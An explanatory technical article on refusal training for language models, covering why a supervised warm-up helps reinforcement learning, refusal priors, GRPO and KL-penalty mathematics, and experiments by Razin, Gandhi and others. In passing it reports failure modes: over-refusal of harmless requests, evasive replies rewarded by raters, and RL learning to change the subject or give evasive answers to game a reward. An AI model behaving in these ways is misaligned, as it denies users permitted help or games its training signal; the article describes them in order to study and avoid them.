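# Supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning: teaching language models to refuse

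## What refusal training involves: base models, demonstrations and rewards

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. It usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training strengthens the ones that score well. RL can only score answers the model produces, so many developers run a short supervised stage first so that some of those answers are refusals. How long that stage should last, and whether RL needs it at all, are open questions.

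### One request, three models

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, discusses a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. How a model responds to this request depends on its training.

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training as an assistant. It treats the request as the start of a document and continues it. Asked for the capital of France, for example, a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After the wifi request, it might write similar questions, a set of instructions, or a forum reply scolding the writer, since all of these are plausible continuations.

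A *helpful-only model* has been trained to follow instructions but has had no safety training, so it has had no practice in declining requests. The one that Bai and colleagues used complied, answering "Sure thing" and naming an invented app for the job. Developers build such models as a starting point. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), for instance, begins with a model trained for helpfulness on data unrelated to safety.

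A safety-trained model declines. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to say that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy, advise against it and mention possible legal trouble. Developers differ on what a refusal should contain. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) distinguish a hard refusal, which briefly apologises and says the model cannot comply, from a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the user's emotional state and suits requests about self-harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5, favours refusals that give a short reason and offer constructive alternatives.

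### Sampling and imitation

A language model can decline the wifi request one time and supply instructions the next, because its answers are sampled at random. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), a program draws a token according to those probabilities, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

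The *refusal prior* is the probability that a model, before safety training, declines a harmful request in a sampled answer. It is the total probability of all the wordings that count as declining. A model may refuse fairly often even if each particular wording is very unlikely, because there are so many of them.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) changes these probabilities directly. It trains the model on *demonstrations*, which are prompts paired with written examples of the wanted answer, sometimes including the reasoning that leads up to it. Training adjusts the model to make each token of the answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. It does this by reducing the sum of the negative logarithms of the answer tokens' probabilities. The adjustment is strongest for tokens to which the model had assigned a low probability. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens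 out of the sum, as Lambert explains, so that the model learns to write replies rather than requests.

Because the developer supplies the answer, SFT works even for answers that the model would almost never produce on its own. It also needs few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making about 5% of the training examples refusals was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts. Developers still add RL because imitation fits the model to particular texts, whereas RL scores whole answers, including bad ones that no demonstration would contain. Bai and colleagues credit their supervised stage with a large improvement over the initial model and their RL stage with a further gain in performance and reliability.

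### Reinforcement learning on groups of answers

In RL, the model learns from its own answers rather than from demonstrations. The developer samples one or more answers to a prompt from the current model, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make answers with above-average scores more probable and answers with below-average scores less probable. Each scored answer is a *rollout*, its score is the *reward*, and its *advantage* is its score minus the average score for its prompt.

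To estimate the average reward, an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often as large as the model itself. Group-based methods don't need this network. They draw several rollouts for the same prompt, called a *group*, and compare them with each other.

Suppose a developer samples a group of eight rollouts for the wifi request. Two decline and receive a reward of 1, and six comply and receive 0, so the group's average reward is 0.25. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training on mathematics problems. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the *reward standard deviation*, a measure of how much the reward varies across the rollouts for one prompt. Here the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each refusal gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each compliant answer gets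 about −0.58. The update then makes every token of the two refusals somewhat more probable and every token of the six other answers somewhat less probable.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other seven and does not divide by the standard deviation. For a refusal, one of the other seven rollouts is also a refusal, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7, about +0.86. For a compliant answer, two of the other seven are refusals, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7, about −0.29. Both methods strengthen the same answers, but by different amounts, and both can strengthen only refusals that the model wrote itself. A larger group is more likely to include a refusal but takes more computing time. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

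Most RL methods for language models can also include a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving away from the starting model's distribution of answers. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model change more to increase reward. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and Lambert notes that many recent runs aimed at reasoning drop the penalty altogether. The starting model is usually the one produced by SFT, so a supervised stage that teaches refusals also changes which model the penalty keeps training close to. Without that stage, the penalty pulls the model back towards one that may seldom refuse.

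### Where the reward comes from

A *reward model* takes a request and an answer and returns a number for the answer's quality. For refusals, developers have three main options.

The simplest source of reward is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. On requests already labelled harmful, the developer can give 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance, and on harmless requests the reverse. This method needs few resources and is easy to check, but it gives a curt refusal the same score as a considerate one. Classifiers also help label the requests. Mu and colleagues used a moderation model, which detects unsafe content, to find and label prompts for RL. Their set of about 6,700 conversations deliberately included requests that the model should fulfil.

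A preference model learns from comparisons in which judges pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. It learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a judge would choose the first answer over the second. Bai and colleagues took their comparisons of helpfulness from people and their comparisons of harmlessness from a language model, which chose between two answers according to a written principle. Preference models reproduce the tendencies of their judges. In Anthropic's earlier work, human raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the resulting assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation. Some of Mu and colleagues' annotators favoured answers on self-harm that gave a United States hotline number, which is of no use to people elsewhere.

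The third option is a grader, a language model that scores answers against a written policy. Mu and colleagues broke their policy into small yes-or-no statements, such as whether the answer contains a short apology, whether it states an inability to comply and whether it criticises the user. The grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. A weighted sum of these probabilities gives a score, which the developer adds to the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness. Splitting the policy up makes each judgement easier, but the grader still has to be capable. On statements the researchers had labelled by hand, average accuracy rose from about 44% for the smallest grader to about 94% for the largest.

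Yuan and colleagues instead score each answer for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and multiply the two scores. An answer that seriously violates the policy scores zero, however useful it is. A bare refusal to the wifi request would be safe but score low, while a refusal that explained itself and suggested asking the neighbour for access could score well. The best answer under this reward therefore differs from the short apology that suits a hard-refusal rule. The demonstrations have to match the reward, and Yuan and colleagues changed them too. Their supervised stage teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that stays at a safe level of detail, and a refusal with alternatives.

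### The warm-up and the claim behind it

A *warm-up* is a short SFT stage that developers run before RL so that the desired behaviour appears in the model's own samples. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their supervised stage was meant to shift the distribution of the model's responses, reducing the need for exploration and the length of the RL stage. OpenAI describes the corresponding step in deliberative alignment as giving the model "a strong prior for safe reasoning".

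The term "cold start" has conflicting meanings. DeepSeek used it for the supervised stage before RL in its reasoning model R1. *RULE* (2025), which deals with making models refuse questions about material they are meant to forget, uses it for RL with no supervised stage.

A warm-up can also do harm. *Over-refusal* is declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to secure one's own wifi. It is the obvious way for refusal training to go wrong, since a model that declines everything never gives a harmful answer. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* puts the usefulness of such a model at zero. *Behaviour drift* is the wider term for unintended changes caused by training, such as a preachy tone or weaker performance on unrelated tasks. A developer who could skip the warm-up would avoid whatever share of these problems it causes.

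The strong form of the argument for keeping the warm-up is that RL cannot teach a refusal that the model never samples. If all eight rollouts for the wifi request comply and score 0, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards give no direction in which to change the model. "Never" here means not within the number of rollouts the developer can practically run, since ordinary sampling gives almost any sentence a tiny probability.

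According to the weak form, refusals do appear occasionally, but RL learns them very slowly or learns something else instead. If seven of the eight rollouts give instructions for breaking into the network and the eighth switches to the topic of pizza, a reward that only checks for harmful content scores the eighth highest, and RL trains the model to change the subject. Mu and colleagues included a statement in their policy for this fault, which they called an illogical continuation.

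The strong form follows from how RL computes its updates, so it hardly needs an experiment, but whether its condition holds must be checked for each model. The base models in *SafeEvo* (2026) already refused between 15% and 48% of harmful requests. The weak form is a matter of degree, and only comparing training runs with and without a warm-up can settle it. Outside safety, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of models that search for and assemble information, found that about half of the papers it tabulated skipped the supervised stage for simplicity, while the others reported steadier early training and faster learning with it. On refusals, *RULE* reports limited success from RL alone. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers used a special prompt to elicit refusals, then left it out when they updated the model. *RULE* attributes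 the poor result to this mismatch.

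## Why reinforcement learning stalls when refusals are almost never sampled

How slowly RL learns a rare refusal depends mostly on the refusal prior. This is easiest to see in a hypothetical model that can only refuse the wifi request or give instructions.

### The push on each answer

A language model gives each option a number called a logit. The softmax function sets the probability π(a) of option a to the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Raising one option's logit therefore raises its probability and lowers every other option's.

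RL tries to raise the expected reward J, which is the average of the options' rewards weighted by their probabilities. Suppose training nudges the logit of option a upwards. The probability of a grows at the rate π(a) × (1 − π(a)), and the probability of each other option b shrinks at the rate π(a) × π(b). Multiplying each change by that option's reward r and adding the results gives the effect on J:

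effect on J = π(a) × (r(a) − J)

The second factor is the option's advantage, measured against the true average instead of a group's average. Policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, change each logit in proportion to its effect on J, so an option's logit moves in proportion to its probability times its advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to work out how fast such methods converge. The research group Geodesic uses it in a 2026 toy model of how a language model's starting behaviour shapes what it learns from RL.

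Suppose a refusal earns a reward of 1, giving the instructions earns 0, and the model initially refuses with probability p. The expected reward is then p, and its gradient with respect to the refusal's logit is p(1 − p). SFT on a demonstrated refusal maximizes log p instead, which gives a gradient of 1 − p. At p = 0.001, the gradients are about 0.001 for RL and 0.999 for SFT. The RL gradient has the extra factor of p because RL rewards a refusal only when the model samples one, while SFT trains on the demonstration however rarely the model would have written it.

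This factor of p also applies to real networks, which have billions of parameters and no single logit for "refuse". With a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for anything else, any model's expected reward is p, its probability of refusing. The gradient of p, which is the change in the model's parameters that raises p fastest, always equals p times the gradient of ln p, so the same small factor multiplies the expected update.

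The gradient can also be tiny when the model is far from the best behaviour. Mei and colleagues give an example with three options that earn rewards of 5, 4 and 4. If the best option has a probability of 0.001 and the other two share the rest almost equally, the expected reward is 4.001, almost a point below the maximum, but the gradient has a length of only about 0.0012. A developer who looked only at the gradient might think that training had finished.

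### How many refusals a run would sample

Developers cannot calculate the expected update for a real model, so they estimate it from rollouts. With eight rollouts per prompt, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − p)^8, where p is the model's prior probability of refusing. The table applies this formula to three priors and to a run of 6,000 groups of eight, or 48,000 rollouts.

| Refusal prior | Chance of a refusal in a group of eight | Expected refusals in 48,000 rollouts | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance of one refusal |
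|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 2,400 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 48 | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 0.05 | about 3 million |

These counts assume that the model does not change during training. In fact, each rewarded refusal makes later ones more likely, so a run that starts with a refusal rate of 0.05 will sample far more than 2,400 refusals. A run that starts at one in a million will most likely never learn to refuse, because there is about a 95% chance that none of its 48,000 rollouts contains a refusal.

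Larger groups help less than they seem to, because the number of refusals depends on the total number of rollouts, not on how the developer groups them. At p = 0.001, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 rollouts raises the chance that a group includes a refusal from 0.8% to 6.2%. But the same 48,000 rollouts now make only 750 groups, and about 46 of them include a refusal, compared with 48 of the 6,000 smaller groups.

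RL also needs some rollouts that do not refuse, because it learns by comparing them with the ones that do. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the chance that a group of G rollouts has mixed rewards as 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, where p is the chance that a single rollout is rewarded. For small p this is roughly G × p, and training stalls when G × p is far below 1 on most prompts. The chance of mixed rewards is highest at p = 0.5, where about 99% of groups of eight are mixed.

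The formula implies that a model's average refusal rate does not determine how many of its groups are mixed. Two models can both refuse 5% of harmful requests overall. If the first refuses each request 5% of the time, about a third of its groups will be mixed. If the second always refuses one request in twenty and never refuses the others, none of its groups will be mixed, and they will provide no training signal for RL. Liao and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given average, more variation in p can only make mixed groups rarer.

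Some well-known successes of RL without a warm-up started from models that already gave correct answers fairly often. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL with no supervised stage. At the start of training, it already solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question, and at that success rate, a set of 16 would include at least one correct answer about 93% of the time.

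### What the update does with a rare refusal

When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that the reward part of the update then vanishes, whether every rollout succeeded or every one failed. This matters little if all eight responses to a harmful request are refusals, but if all eight give instructions, the model still needs to learn to refuse and the rewards don't help it do so. Dividing by the reward standard deviation doesn't help, since that is zero too, and programs add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that only the KL penalty still acts on such a group.

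If one of the eight rollouts refuses, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven other answers about −0.38. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general formulas for rewards of 0 and 1. A success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of successes. A success's advantage grows as successes become rarer, and *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

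GRPO therefore makes a larger update from a rare refusal than plain RL does, but only when a refusal is sampled. In the two-option model at p = 0.001, with groups of eight, the average gradient on the refusal's logit is about 0.0009 without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and about 0.0026 with it. SFT's gradient is still nearly 400 times larger than GRPO's.

### A bound that applies to real networks

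The two-option model leaves open whether other rewards or other networks might escape the problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a theorem that covers any model whose outputs pass through a softmax. For a given prompt, let σ be the reward standard deviation across the model's possible answers, L the length of an answer in tokens, and γ a measure of how strongly the parameters affect the logits. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the length of the expected gradient for that prompt is at most

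6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3)

The proof splits the possible answers into two groups, according to whether their reward is more than some cutoff c from the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the answers beyond the cutoff have a total probability of at most σ²/c², so they contribute at most 4Lγσ²/c² to the gradient. The remaining answers all have nearly the same reward, so their contributions largely cancel and leave at most 2Lγc. Choosing c = σ^(2/3) and adding the two parts gives the bound, 6Lγσ^(2/3).

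The formula does not include the average reward, so the gradient is small both for a model that always complies and for one that always refuses, because σ is small in both cases. The theorem also holds for PPO at the start of each iteration. Razin and colleagues consider raising the learning rate a poor remedy because it enlarges every prompt's contribution, leaving those with a small σ negligible relative to the rest. For the same reason, they expect little from optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the update for a whole batch of prompts.

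The bound is loose as a numerical estimate. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.001, σ^(2/3) falls about sixfold, from 0.63 to 0.1, while the true push in the two-option model falls 250-fold. The theorem is useful because it is general and because developers can measure the spread of rewards on each prompt before RL begins. It does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which partly offsets the effect on prompts whose groups are mixed.

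Razin and colleagues also compare training times for a model that initially gives every wrong answer to a prompt the same probability and the right answer a lower one. The time RL needs to make the right answer the most likely one grows at least in proportion to 1/σ², while the time SFT needs grows no faster than ln(1/σ).

In the two-option model, RL takes much longer than SFT to make rare refusals common. If training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, raising the probability of refusal from 0.1% to 50% takes about 506 units for RL with exact gradients and about 4 for SFT. Starting from one in a million, RL needs about 500,000 units and SFT about 7. RL progresses most slowly when refusals are rarest, so roughly half of its 506 units are spent on the first doubling, from 0.1% to 0.2%. A short SFT warm-up would avoid most of this delay. Two units of SFT would raise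 the probability from 0.1% to 5%, and RL could then reach 50% in about 12 more.

This second result applies to a setting much simpler than a language model. A linear model chooses one label from a fixed list and is trained with a vanishingly small learning rate. Its inputs are orthonormal (unit vectors at right angles to each other), so training on one has no effect on the others. In a real model, learning to refuse one request usually changes the answers to similar requests, which could make RL much faster than the theorem suggests. The ratio of 506 to 4 therefore illustrates the mechanism but isn't a forecast for real models.

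### Missing samples and small gradients

A low refusal prior creates two separate obstacles. First, a run may contain no refusals, in which case the estimated gradient is zero although the true gradient is not. Liao and colleagues call this a "finite-sample pathology", since the underlying objective need not be flat. Second, the true gradient is itself tiny. With a million rollouts per prompt, a developer could estimate the gradient at a refusal probability of 0.001 quite accurately, but it would still be 0.001. In experiments small enough for Razin and colleagues to compute the gradient exactly, RL remained very slow on inputs whose rewards varied little.

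The two obstacles have different remedies. More rollouts make a refusal more likely to appear, but they don't strengthen the average push toward refusing. Larger steps, or GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, strengthen that push, but only on prompts where a refusal has been sampled. A demonstration addresses both obstacles, because the developer supplies the refusal and the push it produces is close to 1.

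Chance in sampling also affects the outcome. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started from the same probabilities reached different results depending on what they sampled in the first few steps. The variation shrank with larger batches and a lower learning rate. At p = 0.001, the first refusal might appear in the fiftieth group or the three-hundredth, so two runs with identical settings could look quite different for a while.

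### What the KL penalty allows

The KL penalty is a third possible obstacle. If the starting model almost never refuses, the best policy under the penalty may almost never refuse either, depending on the penalty's coefficient β.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the distribution that RL with a KL penalty is aiming for. If π0(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward, the optimum is

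π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from a short argument, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in full. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the average of ln(π(y)/π0(y)). At its maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing. That requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π0(y)) to be the same for every answer, and solving for π(y) gives the formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reaches the same result by rewriting the objective as a distance from π*.

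With a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, which raises a prior refusal probability of one in a million to about 2%, so the penalty would prevent the model from learning to refuse reliably. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is about 72 billion and the optimal refusal probability is above 99.99%. At β = 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, it is effectively 1. For this prior, the optimal policy refuses half the time when β is about 0.07.

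Those figures use the reward without normalization. GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, which gives it more weight relative to the penalty. In Mroueh's analysis, the target odds of success in each round are the starting odds times exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))), where p is the current success rate. The square root is at most 0.5, so the factor is at least exp(2/β). Even at β = 0.1, that turns a starting probability of one in a million into a target above 99%. Mroueh assumes a starting probability above zero and solves for the best distribution exactly in each round, so the analysis does not account for sampling.

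With the weak penalties now common, the optimal model refuses, but it is difficult to reach through training. Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one.

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) relate the penalty to the number of samples needed by algorithms that learn only by sampling answers and requesting their rewards. They define coverage as the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the optimum and its probability under the starting model. In the worst case, and up to constant factors, such an algorithm needs at least as many samples as the smaller of coverage and exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. If the starting model refuses one time in a million, the bound is about a million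 samples at β = 0.001 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The stronger penalty lowers the bound only because the optimum under it refuses 2% of the time. The paper also shows that better exploration can reduce the number of answers that need scoring, but not the minimum number that must be sampled. The bound does not apply to learning from demonstrations, which give the learner good answers that it did not have to find.

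### Graded rewards

Unlike the 0-or-1 reward mostly assumed so far, a graded reward can rank answers that all fall short of a refusal. Suppose none of the eight answers to the wifi request is a refusal, but one warns that the plan is illegal and leaves out the working steps. A classifier that checks only for refusals gives all eight a 0. A grader that gives this answer 0.3 and the others 0 creates a difference in reward that RL can use to move the model towards partial caution. The model may then produce full refusals more often.

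GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so an answer that scores 0.3 when the other seven score 0 gets the same advantage, +2.65, as a complete refusal that scored 1 would. This helps if small differences in the grader's scores reflect real differences between the answers, but if they are noise, RL amplifies the noise just as strongly.

The grades also have to differ among the answers that the model actually writes. Under Yuan and colleagues' reward, eight full sets of instructions would all score zero, so the reward would be no more informative than a binary one. Mu and colleagues' reward includes a score for helpfulness, so eight compliant answers would probably get different scores, but perhaps mainly because some are more helpful than others. RL could then favour the clearest instructions. The safety reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* was trained on safe-or-unsafe labels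 for answers to 106,000 prompts. These labels don't show which of two unsafe answers is closer to a refusal. Razin and colleagues found almost no spread in rewards on many inputs, even with graded measures of text quality, because the untrained model's answers were all about equally bad.

Training can also initially favor a response that scores well over the one that scores best. Mei and colleagues consider three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Under the policy gradient formula, the logit of the second-best option at first rises more than four times as fast as that of the best. With exact gradients, the model eventually settles on the best option, but this can take a long time. For refusals, the second-best option might be an evasive answer that the grader scores almost as highly as a proper refusal.

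When a model never succeeds, scoring each step of its answers can supply the missing contrast only if the steps are judged by something other than how often they lead to success. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested four methods on a puzzle in which a small language model had to find the route from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its ten branches, each ten points long. The model never succeeded at the start. Two of the methods estimate the value of each step from how often answers that continue from it succeed. No continuation succeeded, so every step had the same value and the extra rewards were all zero. Plain RL and a method that encourages varied answers also failed. All four methods worked on a graph with three branches of three points, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

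### Learning that carries over between prompts

The problem is also less severe because refusal rates differ across prompts. A model that never declines the wifi request may decline a request for a bomb recipe one time in five, and RL training on the bomb request can make it more likely to decline other requests. Razin and colleagues' second theorem assumes orthonormal inputs, which excludes this effect.

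Prakash and Buvanesh filled half of the training set with graphs that had five branches of five points, which the model sometimes solved. Without any change to the algorithm or the reward, ordinary RL then taught the model to solve the large graphs on which every method had failed. The choice of easier problems mattered. With two branches of five points, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. With five branches of two points, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections. Neither habit helped on the large graphs.

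Easy requests would be a bad choice for teaching refusal if the model could recognise them by a few alarming words. RL on them might teach it to react to those words, which the wifi request doesn't contain. Still, refusal probably transfers more easily than route-finding, because the same opening sentence can decline very different requests, so the model mainly has to learn when to use it.

There is little direct evidence from safety training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the model learned nothing from GRPO on 30 prompts, but began to learn after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. A larger set is more likely to include prompts whose groups are mixed, which is the paper's explanation. However, the researchers did not record how many groups had zero advantage, and some of those may well have been groups of eight refusals, since training used a system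 prompt instructing the model to behave safely.

A handful of learnable prompts may not be enough for reinforcement learning to work. Liao and colleagues trained a model on 4,500 mathematics problems chosen because earlier training had never produced a correct answer to them. They used 32 rollouts per problem to increase the chance of a correct answer. In one comparison, the model's accuracy on six benchmarks fell as training went on, which they attributed to overfitting to the few problems it could solve.

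## What experiments show about RL with and without a warm-up

In 2023, Razin and colleagues tested whether RL stalls on prompts whose rewards barely vary, and whether a small amount of SFT fixes the problem. They used GPT-2 and T5-base, which were small models even then, and none of their tasks involved safety. The results are therefore old and indirect evidence about refusals, but the experiments test the mechanism more carefully than most later work.

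### Seven text tasks

The tasks came from GRUE, a benchmark for training language models by RL. In NarrativeQA, for example, the model answers questions about a passage, and in ToTTo it describes a table in one sentence. For each of seven datasets, the researchers trained one copy of the model with PPO and another with SFT on reference answers. The reward for PPO was either a standard measure of text quality or the score of a learned reward model, depending on the dataset.

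Before training, they sampled ten answers to each of 5,000 prompts per dataset and recorded how much the rewards varied. NarrativeQA, ToTTo and a third dataset, CommonGen, contained many prompts for which the rewards were low and barely varied. NarrativeQA and ToTTo also looked least like the models' original training text. Given a passage and a question, the model often just continued the passage, so all its answers scored about equally badly.

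RL mostly improved the prompts whose rewards already varied. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the size of its later change in average reward was 0.48 for RL and 0.05 for SFT. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, it was 0.72 for both methods, because most prompts with little variation there already had high rewards and didn't need to improve. Across the seven datasets, RL fell further behind SFT where low-variation prompts were more common, but the datasets also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that low variation was the cause.

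The comparison most relevant to the warm-up used NarrativeQA. Razin and colleagues ran RL with its default settings, with three higher learning rates, with three higher temperatures and with three strengths of entropy bonus. A higher temperature makes the model sample unlikely tokens more often. An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread out. For each set of three, the table gives the setting with the highest training reward.

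| Training on NarrativeQA | Reward on training prompts | Reward on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone, default settings | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| RL with a higher learning rate | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| RL with a higher temperature | 0.077 | 0.118 |
| RL with an entropy bonus | 0.080 | 0.113 |
| SFT, then RL with default settings | 0.537 | 0.544 |

None of the nine adjusted runs beat the default on training prompts. Raising the temperature or adding an entropy bonus makes a model's answers more varied, but a language model can produce so many texts that extra randomness rarely leads to a good one. On the wifi request, a higher temperature would probably produce garbled instructions more often than refusals.

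SFT could have produced most of the 0.537 reward directly, without the warm-up helping RL, so Razin and colleagues also measured how much the reward rose during the RL stage alone. That gain was roughly 5 to 18 times larger after a warm-up than without one, depending on the warm-up's length and the number of demonstrations.

They then tested how small the warm-up could be. With 40% of the usual training steps and demonstrations for only 1% of the prompts, the final reward on NarrativeQA was 96% of what the full warm-up achieved. The shortened warm-up also left far fewer prompts with little reward variation, consistent with the theory. These few demonstrations probably taught the model to answer questions instead of continuing the passage, since they can't have taught it the answers to the other 99% of the questions.

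It is less clear that so few demonstrations would be enough for refusals. A base model may also need to learn to reply to requests. A helpful-only model already does this, but it reliably complies with requests it should refuse, so its warm-up has to change when it complies rather than teach it the format of a reply. Razin and colleagues list reversing an existing behaviour as one situation where they expect RL to stall, but their text tasks mostly tested the other, where the task's text differs from the model's original training text.

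### RL with exact gradients

The text experiments can't show whether RL failed because it sampled no good answers or because the gradient itself was tiny. Razin and colleagues ruled out the first explanation by using tasks with so few possible answers that they could look up the reward for each one and compute the expected gradient exactly.

The researchers used three classification datasets of handwritten digits, small photographs, and pairs of sentences rated for similarity. They first gave each training example several acceptable labels, most of them chosen at random, and trained a network until it divided its probability roughly evenly among them. In the second stage, each example had a single correct label, which earned a reward of 1, and every other label earned −1. For some examples, the correct label was one of the acceptable labels from the first stage. For the rest, the researchers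 chose a label outside that set, so nearly all of the network's answers earned −1.

RL did well on the first kind of example. On the second kind, it failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with the exact gradient and no need to explore. SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on both kinds. In another version, the low-variation examples started with a fairly high average reward and RL still could not maximize it, so the obstacle was the lack of variation rather than the low starting reward.

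This experiment resembles refusal training for a helpful-only model more closely than the text tasks do, because the first stage had taught the network to prefer other answers. A base model has not been trained against refusing. If its pretraining text contained enough scoldings and refusals, many harmful requests may be more like the examples that RL handled easily. Classifiers with a handful of labels are also very different from models that write paragraphs. Each label in these tasks was either right or wrong, whereas a cautious but incomplete refusal can be partly right.

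### Supplying behaviour or supplying correct answers

A demonstration gives the model both a way of responding and a correct answer. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. Their task was Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

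Researchers trained two base models of about three billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using identical PPO runs of 250 steps, with four rollouts per prompt. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% correct, while Llama reached about 30%.

To explain the gap, the researchers used a language model to count four behaviors in the answers: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of these behaviors overall than the small Llama model but still seldom backtracked, so size alone didn't remove the difference.

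The researchers then fine-tuned the models briefly on worked Countdown solutions before RL, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions so that they displayed chosen habits. Five sets of solutions included backtracking, alone or combined with other habits. After priming on these, Llama improved substantially under RL and matched Qwen's progress. When the solutions contained all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and checking and weakened the other two.

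Two control sets tested whether the benefit of priming came from the extra length of the answers. One contained empty reasoning, and the other placeholder tokens that matched the length of the real solutions. Llama finished at about 30 to 35% with either set, no better than without priming. Empty reasoning harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring behaviours it already had, so a badly chosen warm-up can remove behaviour that RL would otherwise have used.

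The most informative set contained only solutions that showed all four habits but reached the wrong answer. Llama primed on this set performed as well after RL as Llama primed on correct solutions. The priming therefore helped by making useful behaviour common enough for RL to build on, and the model learned to reach correct answers during RL.

Claude's solutions could also have taught Llama things other than the four habits, so Gandhi and colleagues tested the habits more directly. They sorted mathematical web pages into those that showed the habits and those that mostly did not, had a language model rewrite both sets in the same format, and continued Llama's original training on one set or the other. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens. After RL, Llama matched Qwen if it had trained on the first set, but improved little if it had trained on the second. The two sets differed mainly in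 the habits, so this is good evidence that the habits themselves mattered, at least for two small models and one puzzle.

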